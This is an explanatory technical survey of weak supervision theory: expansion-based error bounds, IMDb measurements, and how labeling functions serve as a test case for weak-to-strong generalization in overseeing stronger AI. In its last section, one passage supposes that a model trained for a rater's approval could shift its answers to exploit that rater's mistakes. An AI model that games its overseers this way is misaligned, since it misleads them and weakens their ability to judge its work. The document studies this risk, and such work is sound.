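The horizontal distance between the curves at a given accuracy is the number of clean labels that the weak labels save. The team can convert that number into hours and compare it with the time recorded in step 2.

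Xu and colleagues propose a shortcut for teams that can't measure the whole curve. They compare a model trained only on the clean labels with one trained almost entirely on weak labels, and add the weak labels only if the weakly trained model scores higher on clean validation examples. This rule correctly predicted whether weak labels would help in 39 of 42 cases, though with 10 or 20 clean labels its prediction sometimes depended on the random draw. The rule was designed for mixed training and can mislead a team that uses continuous fine-tuning. On IMDb, ChemProt and SemEval, the largest clean sets produced better models than the weak labels did, so the rule would have rejected the weak labels. Using both still improved accuracy by another 2 to 6 points.

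## Conditions under which the end model provably improves on its labels

In 2024, Lang and colleagues proved error bounds that can explain why an end model improves on its labels, which the first guarantees for weak supervision could not. The bounds require that wrongly labeled examples have enough correctly labeled neighbors and that the end model give most neighbors the same label. When both conditions hold strongly enough, the bound on the end model's error falls below the error rate of the weak labels. A similar bound covers examples on which every labeling function abstains.

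### Wrong labels that are not random

Labeling functions return the same labels every time they run on the same example. On sentence 4 of the toy matrix, "None of the patients taking G developed H", they always return the same wrong label. Lang and colleagues therefore treat the weak label as a fixed function of the input, so on any given example it is right, wrong or missing. Other theories of learning from wrong labels often assume that a random process flips the correct labels, commonly with the same probability for every example of a class.

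Fixed labels make the problem harder because more data doesn't average out the mistakes. Reweighting, the usual correction for a skewed sample, doesn't help either, since it gives extra weight to underrepresented examples and the training set has no uncovered examples.

The analysis considers each true class separately and divides its examples into those with a correct weak label, a wrong one, or none. Among the covered examples, meaning those with a weak label, the share labeled wrongly is *a*, which must be below one half. The analysis uses only the final hard labels, so the results apply to majority vote or any other label model, but not directly to training on probabilistic labels.

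### Neighborhoods, robustness and expansion

The neighborhood N(x) of an example x is the set of examples that count as similar to it. For a movie review, it could be all fluent paraphrases, or all reviews whose embeddings lie within a certain distance. The theorems hold for any symmetric choice of neighborhood, meaning that if x is a neighbor of z, then z is a neighbor of x.

An end model is robust at x if it gives every neighbor of x the same label as x. A model that checks only for the word "incredible" is unlikely to be robust at a review containing it, because a paraphrase without the word could get a different label.

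Expansion describes how well one group of examples connects to another. For two groups A and B, (c, q)-expansion means that every subset U containing more than a share q of B satisfies

P(N(U) | A) > c · P(U | B).

Here P(U | B) is the share of B that lies in U, and P(N(U) | A) is the share of A that has a neighbor in U. With c = 0.8, the neighbors of any half of B make up more than 40% of A. (In this section, c is the expansion rate and not the coverage.)

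The theorems require this only of subsets that the chosen type of end model can produce, such as the correctly labeled reviews that some linear classifier gets right. Requiring it of every subset would be too strict. A more flexible type of model can produce more subsets, including odd ones with few neighbors. Expansion therefore depends on the type of end model as well as the data.

### The bound for covered examples

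Suppose 1,000 covered reviews are all truly negative. The rule labels 900 of them correctly and 100 wrongly, so a = 0.1. The correctly labeled reviews expand into the wrongly labeled ones at a rate of c = 0.8, and the end model is robust at every review.

The neighbors of the 900 correctly labeled reviews include at least 80 of the other 100. The model gives neighbors the same label, so if it is right on all 900, it is also right on those 80, where the weak labels are wrong. It therefore can't copy all 1,000 labels. To reproduce any of those 80 wrong labels, it would have to misclassify that review's correctly labeled neighbors, which would raise its training error.

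Now suppose the trained model disagrees with 100 of the 1,000 weak labels. Even if all 100 disagreements fall on the 900 correctly labeled reviews, the model is right on at least three quarters of those 900. By expansion, it is also right on at least 0.75 × 0.8 = 60% of the 100 wrongly labeled reviews. At least 60 of the disagreements are therefore corrections, so at most 40 are new errors. At most 40 wrong labels remain uncorrected, so the model makes at most 80 errors, compared with 100 for the weak labels.

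Theorem 4.1 in the paper is the general form of this argument. Let d be the share of covered examples in the class on which the end model disagrees with the weak label, and r the share at which it isn't robust. Then its error on those examples is at most

d + a(1 − 1.5c) + r · 2a / (1 − 2a).

Without expansion, the best available bound is d + a, which is 20% in the example. It allows for the worst case, in which every disagreement is a new error and the model reproduces every wrong label. Expansion guarantees that the model corrects at least 0.75c of the wrong labels. Each correction lowers the worst-case error count by two, because that count included it once as a new error and once as a reproduced wrong label. This doubling gives the factor of 1.5. The last term accounts for imperfect robustness. At a = 0.1 its coefficient is 0.25, so if the model isn't robust at 10% of the examples, the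 bound rises by 2.5 percentage points.

The theorem also requires the threshold q to be below 0.75(1 − 2a), so that the relevant sets are large enough to expand. Finally, it requires the share of examples on which the model disagrees with the weak label or isn't robust to be at most (1 − a + 3ca)/4, which is 28.5% in the example. This limit guarantees that the model is right on three quarters of the correctly labeled reviews.

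If the model is robust everywhere, the theorem guarantees pseudolabel correction whenever d is below 1.5ca, so a closer fit to the weak labels improves the bound. A very close fit can also be a sign of copying, but a robust model can reach a low training error only by fitting the correct labels, because fitting the wrong ones too would break the robustness condition.

Three quarters is a cautious figure, and repeating the argument improves on it. If the model makes at most 40 new errors, it is right on at least 860 of the 900 reviews, or 95.6%. It is then right on at least 76 of the wrongly labeled ones, which leaves room for even fewer new errors. The limit of this process is 44 errors, or 4.4%. The paper's appendix has a tighter version of the theorem that gives this figure directly:

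error ≤ (d − a(2c′ − 1) + 2c′a · r) / (1 − 2c′a), where c′ = c / (1 − a + ca).

### The bound for uncovered examples

The end model never trains on uncovered examples, but robustness links its predictions on them to its predictions on covered examples. Let m be the share of the class's uncovered examples that the model gets wrong, and suppose it is robust at all of them. Theorem 4.2 assumes that the uncovered examples expand at rate c into both the correctly labeled and the wrongly labeled examples.

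The uncovered examples that the model gets wrong have neighbors among the correctly labeled examples, at least a share cm of them. The model is wrong on these neighbors too, so it disagrees with their weak labels. The uncovered examples that it gets right have neighbors among the wrongly labeled examples, at least a share c(1 − m). There the model is right and again disagrees with the weak labels. Adding up the disagreements gives

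d ≥ (1 − a)cm + ac(1 − m), and therefore m ≤ (d − ca) / (c(1 − 2a)).

With the numbers from the example, the end model is wrong on at most 3.1% of the uncovered reviews. The full theorem bounds the error by

max(q, (d − ca) / (c(1 − 2a))) + r · (1 + a / (1 − 2a)),

where r is now the share of uncovered examples at which the model isn't robust. The threshold q appears because smaller sets don't have to expand, so the model could make mistakes on a small isolated group without ever contradicting a weak label. The theorem also requires d + r to be below c(1 − q − a), which rules out a model that gets nearly all of the uncovered examples wrong.

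Neither theorem requires a minimum coverage, so a rule that labels 6% of the data can be enough if the other 94% is well connected to the labeled data.

Blum and Mitchell's 1998 result for two independent views is a special case. In the radiology setting, an exam's neighbors are all exams with the same X-ray, whatever their reports contain. An image model gives them all the same label, so it is perfectly robust, and independence makes c = 1 and q = 0. The bound is then (d − a)/(1 − 2a) for both covered and uncovered examples. In the invented archive where the rule missed 40% of the abnormal exams, an image model that disagreed with the rule's labels on exactly 40% of those exams would have an error bound of zero.

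### The precursor for self-training

In *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) had already used expansion to explain how a model can outperform the model whose predictions it trains on. In their version, any sufficiently small set of examples from one class must have a neighborhood at least c times its own size. They assume that c is greater than 3 and that fewer than a third of the labels in each class are wrong.

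Their training objective penalizes both disagreement with the labels and inconsistency, meaning that a slightly altered input gets a different prediction. The model that minimizes it has an error of at most

(2 / (c − 1)) · (error of the labels) + (2c / (c − 1)) · μ,

where μ is the share of examples that such an alteration can move into another true class. If μ is negligible and c = 6, training removes at least 60% of the error. At c = 3 the first factor is 1 and the guaranteed gain disappears.

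This analysis assumes that every example has a label. To apply it to labeling functions, Lang and colleagues count each uncovered example as wrongly labeled. Under the limit of one third, the functions must therefore cover more than two thirds of every class. At 70% coverage, the limit allows fewer than 5% of the weak labels to be wrong. Few of the real tasks described so far would meet these requirements.

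The two approaches also use expansion in opposite directions. Wei and colleagues require sets of wrongly labeled examples to have enough correctly labeled neighbors, and the minimum rises with the error rate. Theorem 4.1 starts from the correctly labeled examples that the model gets right and holds for any positive expansion rate, although a low rate gives a weak bound.

### Models that are robust only on average

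In the theorems above, an example is non-robust if even one neighbor has a different label. Ordinary classifiers rarely meet this standard, since almost any long review has some odd paraphrase that changes the prediction. Most weak supervision projects also don't train their end models to resist such paraphrases.

Lang and colleagues therefore prove versions that tolerate exceptions. A model is η-robust at an example if it gives a different label to at most a share η of the example's neighbors. A model that rarely labels neighbors differently on average must be η-robust at most examples. If it gives different labels to 1% of randomly chosen pairs of neighbors, then at most 10% of examples can have more than 10% of their neighbors labeled differently. With η = 0.1, the bounds' r, the share of examples where the model is not η-robust, is then at most 0.1.

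In exchange, the data has to satisfy a stronger condition called robust expansion. A set's neighborhood has to stay large even without the links that contribute most to its size, up to a share η of the total weight, where a link between two common examples weighs more than one between two rare ones. For example, a set of correctly labeled reviews might reach many wrongly labeled ones, but only through a few unusual paraphrases. Ordinary expansion counts all of those neighbors, but robust expansion doesn't, because the model could treat exactly those paraphrases differently and still be robust on average. Both theorems hold in the same form when robust expansion replaces ordinary expansion.

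### The IMDb measurements

Expansion is hard to observe because a dataset rarely contains both an example and its close variants. Wei and colleagues got around this with BigGAN, an image generator. For typical misclassified images, they searched its possible outputs and found similar images that the classifier got right. The nearest matches in a sample of 100,000 generated images were much farther away. This suggests that expansion can hold for the full population of images even when it fails for any training set.

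Lang and colleagues generated the missing neighbors for their "incredible" and "horrible" movie-review rules. One review calls watching the film "an incredible burden". A paraphrasing model removed "incredible", and GPT-4 then rewrote the text with "horrible", giving "a horrible burden". The new review means the same but gets the correct weak label. A classifier trained on clean labels filtered out rewrites whose true class seemed to have changed.

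They trained the end model, the linear classifier on SentenceBERT embeddings, on five different random subsets of the covered reviews. For each trained model, they divided the share of wrongly labeled reviews whose rewritten neighbor it classified correctly by the share of correctly labeled reviews that it classified correctly. They used the lowest of the five ratios as the expansion rate.

The table shows the results for covered reviews. As in the paper, class 0 is negative reviews and class 1 is positive reviews. The values for Theorem 4.1 are calculated by putting the measurements into the formula with r = 0, and the tighter bounds are those reported in the paper.

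| Class | Expansion rate c | Weak-label error a | Disagreement d | Theorem 4.1 | Tighter bound | End-model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (negative) | 0.848 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 1 (positive) | 0.497 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

For class 0, Theorem 4.1 gives an error bound of 0.12 + 0.11 × (1 − 1.5 × 0.848) = 0.09, which is below the weak labels' error of 0.11. The tighter version lowers the bound to 0.05. For class 1, the bound is 0.29 + 0.33 × (1 − 1.5 × 0.497) = 0.37, which is above the weak labels' error of 0.33, so the theorem does not guarantee any correction. The end model's measured error on this class was 0.35, also higher than the weak labels' error.

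The central step of the proof also fits the data, assuming the figures for each class come from the same run. The end model was right on about 97% of the correctly labeled negative reviews. With c = 0.848, it should be right on at least 82% of the wrongly labeled ones, and it was right on about 86%. It was right on 77% of the correctly labeled positive reviews, which implies an accuracy of at least 38% on the wrongly labeled ones, and its actual accuracy was 41%.

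For uncovered reviews, the expansion rates into the correctly and the wrongly labeled reviews turned out to be very different:

| Class | Rate into correctly labeled | Rate into wrongly labeled | Theorem 4.2 | Tighter bound | End-model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (negative) | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| 1 (positive) | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

Theorem 4.2 allows only one rate for both directions, so we must use the smaller one. With r and q set to zero, it gives error bounds of 0.82 and 0.58, both worse than guessing. The tighter version allows separate rates and gives 0.37 and 0.33. These bounds show that the end model learned something about reviews with neither keyword, although the bound for class 0 is more than twice the actual error.

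### How much the measurements prove

The calculated bounds all ignore the robustness term. This may not matter much for covered negative reviews, because the tighter bound stays below the weak labels' error as long as the model is robust at about three quarters of them. For uncovered negative reviews, the theorem requires d + r to be below 0.16 × 0.89 = 0.142, even with q = 0. Since d is already 0.12, the theorem applies only if the model is non-robust at no more than about 2% of these reviews, which is a demanding condition if robust means that no paraphrase changes the label.

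The average-case theorems make more realistic assumptions, but they require robust expansion. The experiment measured only ordinary expansion, so these theorems have not been tested directly.

Lang and colleagues also searched for the lowest expansion rate only among the subsets that their trained models produced. Checking every possible subset is computationally intractable, and nobody knows whether an efficient method exists for the smaller family that the theorems use. Another model of the same type could produce a subset with a lower rate, which would make the true bound worse. However, their method tries only one rewritten neighbor per review and can miss others, so it may underestimate the rate for any given subset.

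They do prove that a rate measured on a large sample is unlikely to exceed the true rate by much. The margin shrinks roughly as √(V/n), where n is the number of sampled examples in the group being reached. V is at most the VC dimension of the end model, the largest number of examples this type of model can label in every possible way. For a linear classifier on SentenceBERT's 768 features, the VC dimension is 769. The test set has only about 100 wrongly labeled negative reviews and 165 wrongly labeled positive ones, far too few for the guarantee to be informative here.

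A more basic limitation is that measuring expansion requires true labels and a trained end model. True labels are needed to identify which weak labels are wrong, and the expansion rate depends on which reviews the model gets right. A team with true labels could simply score the end model on them. The paper presents the check as useful evidence for its assumptions, not as a tool for practitioners, and it does serve that purpose. But the bound of 0.05 explains a gain that had already happened, and a team couldn't have calculated the bound before training.

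The bounds also match the outcomes less closely than they appear to. An upper bound above the weak labels' error doesn't predict that correction will fail. On positive reviews, the 35% error comes from the worst of five runs, while the average error was 30.9%, slightly below the rule's 32.9%. For negative reviews, the paper gives a worst error of 4% in one table and an average of 4.5% in another, so the two tables can't describe the same runs. The experiment covers only one dataset, one rule and two classes, so it shows that the bounds can separate a clear gain from a doubtful one, but not how often they would.

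Paraphrases suit this rule unusually well, because changing one word changes the weak label without changing the meaning. They would help little with `lf_ctd_causes`, which looks up the chemical and the disease in a database. Every paraphrase of sentence 4 still names G and H, so the function gives them all the same wrong label. Correctly labeled neighbors would have to come from sentences about other pairs, such as other reports in which no patient fell ill. Whether enough of these exist depends on the other labeling functions and on how the end model represents negation. The theory allows such neighborhoods, but the experiment didn't test any.

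### Bounds from 2025 and 2026

Later papers have mostly reused these conditions in other settings. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) cites the bounds to justify filtering a language model's weak training labels, because reducing *a* lowers the bound if the remaining examples still resemble the full data. *COSMOS* (2026) assumes expansion and robustness in federated learning, where separate parties train models together without pooling their data. Neither use adds evidence that labeling functions satisfy the conditions.

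*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training of Multi-head Mask-RCNN Model* (2025) measured expansion on a new task, outlining cell nuclei in brain images. The bound on the end model's error was 0.32, and the observed error was 0.17, which was lower than the error of the labels. The bound held, but it was nearly twice the observed error, which makes it much looser than the bound for negative movie reviews.

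Early stopping can also give a guarantee. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) analyzes a strong model trained on a weak model's labels, under specific assumptions about the data. With enough data, there is a stopping time at which the strong model fits every correct training label and none of the wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in well-pretrained language models, which agreed more with the clean labels early in training. But the labels in the proof come from a trained weak model, and it's not clear that keyword rules or database lookups make the same kind of mistakes.

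*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, in its regression setting, a model trained on weak labels doesn't converge to the correct function, however much data it gets. This is consistent with the expansion bounds, because a model can improve on its labels and still keep some of their errors.

Two recent guarantees do apply to labeling functions. The confidence intervals of Álvarez and colleagues make no assumption about how the functions behave, but they cover the weak labels and not the end model. Li and Cai cover the end model, for squared error and a linear student, and they give a condition under which a gain is certain without any clean labels. The team needs an outside estimate of how well the student could do at best. Let ρ² be an upper limit on its error after training on unlimited clean labels, and let M² be the average squared difference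 between the student's predictions and the weak labels. For a student that learns the projection of its labels, the reduction in error from training lies between

M² − 2ρM and M² + 2ρM.

The gain is certain when M is more than twice ρ, meaning that the student disagrees with its labels by much more than its own limits can explain. If M = 3 and ρ = 1, training lowers the error by at least 3. In the earlier example of two cases that unlabeled data can't tell apart, M and ρ are both 1. The interval runs from −1 to 3, and its ends are exactly the results in the two cases.

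The same paper also derives an approximate crossover point for pipelines that use clean labels only to weight the supervisors. With Gaussian data, the advantage over training on clean labels alone ends near

n ≈ σ²(D − k) / R

clean labels. Here σ² is the variance of the noise in the clean labels, D is the effective number of features that the task requires, and k is at most the number of supervisors minus one. R is the error that remains with the best weights, beyond what the student's own limits cause. For σ² = 1, D = 50, k = 4 and R = 0.05, the crossover is at about 920 labels. Halving R doubles it, so by this formula better supervisors save more clean labels, provided that "better" refers to the errors the student inherits. The formula doesn't cover continuous fine-tuning, which also trains the student on the clean labels.

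## Labeling functions as a test case for weak-to-strong generalization

Companies train AI assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, which works only while the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked what happens when the assistant becomes more capable than its raters, for example when it writes a million lines of complicated code that nobody can check. They couldn't test this directly, so they had a small language model take the place of the people and label training data for a much larger one. They then looked at whether the large model copied the small one's mistakes or surpassed it.

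Whether an end model can outperform its labeling functions is almost the same question as whether a strong model can outperform its weaker supervisor, and researchers began collecting results on end models in 2016. How much we can learn from those results about supervising stronger AI depends on how closely the two settings match.

### The share of the gap that a student recovers

Burns and colleagues compared three models on each task. The weak supervisor is a small model that trains on clean labels for half of the data and then labels the other half. The strong student is a larger pretrained model that trains on those weak labels. The strong ceiling is the same larger model trained on clean labels. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is

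(student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor).

It is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and 1 if weak labels work as well as clean ones.

In one of their smaller experiments, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that was right on 56.6% of the test photographs. The student was a linear classifier on features from DINO, a network pretrained without labels. It reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with clean ones, so its PGR was 7.6/18.3, or 41.5%. A higher PGR doesn't always mean a better student. With a smaller DINO network, the student reached only 60.7%, but its PGR was 57.8% because its ceiling with clean labels was only 63.7%.

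The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest. On 22 language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors but could recover more than 40% when the two models were closer in size. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two ChatGPT answers a person would prefer, which is the closest of the three tasks to how companies train assistants.

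An additional loss term helped on the language tasks. It replaces the training target with

(1 − α) · weak label + α · the student's own prediction, rounded to true or false,

where α rises to 0.75 for the largest students. Sentence 4 of the toy matrix is false but has a weak label of 0.8. If the student gives it a probability of 0.1, its rounded prediction is 0 and the target falls from 0.8 to 0.2, so the student can keep its correct answer. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. Like other forms of self-training, it can also protect a student's confident mistakes.

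OpenAI's public announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), said that a GPT-2-level model could bring out most of GPT-4's capabilities. That claim applies to the language tasks with the extra confidence loss, not to the preference task. The research group EleutherAI later tried several changes to the method and found that only a similar confidence loss showed possible signs of helping consistently.

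PGR also lets us compare these results with those from labeling functions. For Trove, the medical system with BioBERT as its end model, Fries and colleagues reported the three scores needed to calculate it. With the label model as the weak supervisor, BioBERT's PGR in F1 was 59% for chemicals, 34% for drugs, 28% for disorders, 22% for the timing of events, 2% for diseases and −10% for negation.

PGR is misleading when the ceiling is below the supervisor. On Snorkel's married-couples task, the label model, which combines the labeling functions' votes, had an F1 of 57.4, while the end model scored 54.2 whether it was trained on weak labels or hand labels. The numerator and denominator of PGR are therefore both −3.2, which gives a PGR of 100% even though the end model did worse than the label model.

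### Matching the parts

| Programmatic weak supervision | Weak-to-strong experiments |
|---|---|
| Labeling functions and label model | Weak supervisor |
| Weak label | Weak supervisor's prediction |
| End model | Strong student |
| Abstention | Low confidence |
| End model trained on clean labels | Strong ceiling |

Lang and colleagues treat simple rules as a special case of a weak supervisor, and compare the rules' abstentions to examples on which a language model isn't confident. The analogy is weakest for abstentions, because the weak model in Burns and colleagues' main experiments labels every example, so any gain over it is pseudolabel correction. With labeling functions, much of the gain often comes from coverage expansion. An end model's large lead over sparse rules is therefore weak evidence of whether a student can correct the errors of a supervisor that labels every example.

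Burns and colleagues tried making the supervisor abstain by keeping only the 5–20% of examples in each class on which it was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70–80% accurate. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) examines calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Confidence can replace abstention only if the model is reasonably well calibrated.

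In their closest test of coverage expansion, they fine-tuned models on correct labels for chess puzzles with low difficulty ratings, then tested them on all puzzles. Average accuracy rose, but on puzzles rated above 2,000 the models did about as well as before fine-tuning or slightly worse. Labeling functions also tend to cover a skewed set of examples, so an end model trained with accurate rules for easy cases may not learn to handle hard ones.

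### Examples with an easy and a hard pattern

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) tested an explanation based on overlap density in both weak-to-strong generalization and programmatic weak supervision. Overlap density is the share of examples that contain both easy patterns, which the weak source can use, and hard patterns, which only the strong model can learn.

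One simple rule labels a film review positive if it contains "incredible". It correctly labels the invented review "Incredible, and I stayed for the second showing", which also contains a subtler sign of approval. The end model can learn that sign from this example and then recognize as positive a review that says only "I stayed for the second showing", which the rule misses. The review "Incredible!" also gets the right label, but the end model learns nothing from it beyond the rule.

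On this account, the number of overlapping examples limits what the end model can learn. If 5% of 20,000 reviews contain both the easy and the hard pattern, the model has 1,000 examples from which to learn the hard one. In simulations by Shin and colleagues, adding overlapping examples improved accuracy mainly on examples with only the hard pattern. Adding examples with only one kind of pattern didn't produce this gain. In the expansion bounds, the overlapping examples are the correctly labeled neighbors of the hard ones.

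Real data doesn't come divided into these groups, so the team estimated which group each example belonged to without using clean labels. They treated an example as hard-only if the weak source had low confidence in it. They treated a remaining example as overlapping if its internal representation was very similar to that of some hard-only example, and as easy-only otherwise.

The weak supervision experiments used nine WRENCH datasets, with Snorkel's label model as the weak source and a four-layer neural network as the strong model. The table shows the average share of training examples assigned to each group.

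| Dataset | Overlapping | Hard-only | Easy-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals and diseases | 26% | 69% | 5% |
| Census income | 68% | 27% | 6% |
| Commercials in video | 72% | 21% | 7% |
| IMDb reviews | 45% | 49% | 6% |
| Text-message spam | 29% | 66% | 5% |
| Email spam | 66% | 29% | 6% |
| Tennis rallies in video | 78% | 2% | 20% |
| Yelp reviews | 60% | 32% | 8% |
| YouTube spam | 57% | 37% | 7% |

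The team then drew training sets with overlap shares from 0% to 100%. On many of the nine tasks, the network began to outperform the label model as the share rose. Replacing the network with XGBoost, a method that combines decision trees, produced a noisier version of the same trend. In the language-model setting, a model with half a billion parameters supervised one with 8 billion on 19 tasks, and the larger model's improvement again generally rose with the overlap share.

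These results fit the explanation, but the test on labeling functions doesn't isolate the effect of overlap. On eight of the nine datasets, at least three quarters of the non-overlapping examples are hard-only, which by definition are examples the label model had little confidence in. A training set with more overlap therefore probably has more accurate labels too, and that alone could explain the improvement. The simulations are better evidence because adding correctly labeled easy examples didn't help there. Overlap detection is also unstable on some datasets. On IMDb, the estimated overlap had a standard deviation of 26 percentage points across 20 runs.

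If the explanation is right, a team could improve its end model by collecting different unlabeled examples instead of writing better rules. Shin and colleagues tested this with an algorithm that repeatedly sampled from two sources, one with 90% estimated overlap and one with 10%, and learned which to prefer. The algorithm beat random sampling on some tasks, though they don't expect it to work where overlap is rare or hard to detect.

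### Learning which weak labels to trust

People write the rules for when a labeling function abstains. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) instead trained a separate network to determine when to ignore a weak language model. This network, the trust function, uses the weak model's internal activations at the end of an answer to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. The student model then trains only on the answers with the highest estimates.

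Training the trust function requires clean labels, though they can come from a related dataset. For general-knowledge questions, the team trained it on one multiple-choice benchmark and applied it to five others. For mathematics, they trained it on an easier set of problems than the one they filtered. The table gives percent accuracy for the largest student of each family or teacher shown.

| Task | Teacher | Student | Teacher's score | Student before training | All weak labels | Trusted labels | Clean labels |
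|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| General knowledge | OLMo2-1B | OLMo2-13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Competition mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-14B | 6.9 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo2-1B | OLMo2-13B | 28.5 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

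The "all weak labels" column uses a random sample of the same size, so the comparison tests how examples are chosen. On general knowledge, trusted labels worked about as well as clean ones. On chess, Qwen3-14B did better with trusted labels than with clean ones, but OLMo2-13B remained 13 points behind.

In the Qwen3 chess result, most of the advantage over clean labels must have come from the choice of puzzles rather than from the weak teacher's mistakes. The trust function mostly selected easier puzzles, and about 95% of the moves it kept matched the dataset's answers. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues corrected the other 5%, the student's score barely changed, from 44.1 to 43.6. But choosing easy examples can backfire. According to *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, simply filtering out wrong labels can lower the quality of the remaining questions and weaken the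 student on hard ones.

A keyword rule has no internal activations, so this method doesn't transfer directly to labeling functions. The nearest equivalent is the cut statistic, which discards weak labels that disagree with those of similar examples. Trust functions also became less reliable when the form of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. If trust functions need labels for a closely related task, they will be hardest to train where human judgment is weakest.

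### Several weak supervisors

Most labeling projects combine many functions, and recent work has begun to combine several weak models in a similar way. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) trains a student that learns how much weight to give each weak model, starting with the examples on which all the weak models agree. The student usually learned to give the most weight to the most accurate weak model without being given that information. This resembles joint training of a label model and an end model, and both have the risk that the supervisors may agree because they make the same mistake.

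*EnsemW2S* (2025) combines weak language models one token (a piece of text) at a time and reports gains on data similar to and different from the training data. Li and Cai's 2026 theory explicitly includes labeling functions among the possible supervisors. They show that accuracy is a poor guide to choosing a supervisor because a student inherits only the errors it can represent.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) studies the same issue experimentally, using 12 pairs of language models and 15 tasks to test whether the similarity between supervisor and student predicts the gain. Li and Cai cite it as evidence that gains depend on how well the two complement each other as well as on the supervisor's accuracy. Labeling functions may be an unusually favorable case, because a set of keyword rules is very different from a pretrained language model.

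### What makes labeling functions a useful test

The best argument for studying labeling functions is that their mistakes are visible. Burns and colleagues list the effect of different kinds of supervisor error as an open question, and their own tests suggest that it is large. They created several sets of labels that were as accurate as a weak model's but had errors in different places, such as on random examples or on the longest ones, and the students' results varied widely. When the errors fell on the longest examples, students learned them much faster than they learned a real weak model's errors. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training.

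It is difficult to explain a real weak model's errors, but anyone can read a rule and see that it ignores negation. Dong and colleagues, for example, could run their experiments with deleted keywords because they knew which word had caused each label. Researchers can also fix one rule, retrain the end model and see which of its errors disappear.

Labeling functions are also far simpler than the end models they train, so the gap in ability is large. The rule for film reviews only checks for two words, yet a classifier trained on its labels did well even on reviews with neither word. Because people write the rules, they contain human misconceptions in addition to having the limits of a small model. People can also label the test examples correctly, so researchers can measure how often the end model is right when it disagrees with the labeling functions.

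### Where the comparison breaks down

Human errors may be easier for a future model to imitate than the errors of rules or small models are for today's end models. The future model will have learned from enormous amounts of human writing, so it may be very good at predicting what a rater will say. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, but none had been pretrained to imitate small models. To test what happens when imitation is trivial, the team included the weak model's answer in every question. Average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss.

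On this point, keyword rules may be a harder test than small language models. The keyword appears in the text, much like the added answer, and end models often learn to rely on it. But the rules can't stand in for a rater whose mistakes depend on what sounds convincing, because a model trained to get that rater's approval could change its answers to exploit those mistakes.

Labeling functions can also abstain, while a person who must choose between two answers may pick one even without being able to judge them. Suppose 600 of 1,000 examples are easy and 400 are hard. A set of rules that labels only the easy ones, with 90% accuracy, gets 60 wrong. A person who labels all 1,000, with 90% accuracy on the easy examples and 40% on the hard ones, gets 300 wrong. Most of the person's labels on the hard examples are wrong, so more data may not help. However, rules sometimes give a wrong label instead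 of abstaining, as on sentence 4.

A student model may have already learned the answers in pretraining. Before training on any weak labels, Qwen3-14B scored 79.4% on the general-knowledge questions. By Burns and colleagues' formula, that score alone recovers (79.4 − 52.6)/(87.0 − 52.6), or 78% of the gap. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring improvement from the untrained student's score instead of the teacher's. End models for film reviews or spam have a similar advantage, because people widely discuss films and complain about spam online. Models won't have this advantage on tasks that no person can do, because nobody will have written down the answers.

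Some theory assumes the same advantage. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the student has already learned the hard feature from other tasks, so the teacher only has to supply what is specific to the new one. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) likewise emphasizes checking whether the strong model can already answer the question. The DINO experiment is the best evidence that observed answers aren't always necessary, because that network was trained without classification labels. But the task was to recognize ordinary objects, which people do easily.

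The most practical difference is the availability of clean labels. Most successful end models relied on them for tuning or early stopping, and Burns and colleagues found the same dependence. On their language tasks, using clean labels rather than weak ones to choose when to stop training recovered about 10 percentage points more of the gap. They call using clean labels this way cheating, since the labels wouldn't exist for a task that people can't evaluate. They also trained their weak supervisors on clean labels and repeatedly checked results against clean labels during development, although they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks.

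Experiments with labeling functions could remove this advantage by using clean labels only for the final score. Lang and colleagues' film-review classifier came close, since even the decision about when to stop training depended only on weak labels. Repeating that experiment on tasks with several plausible but wrong rules, without revising the rules against clean examples, would much more closely match supervision by people who can't check the answers.
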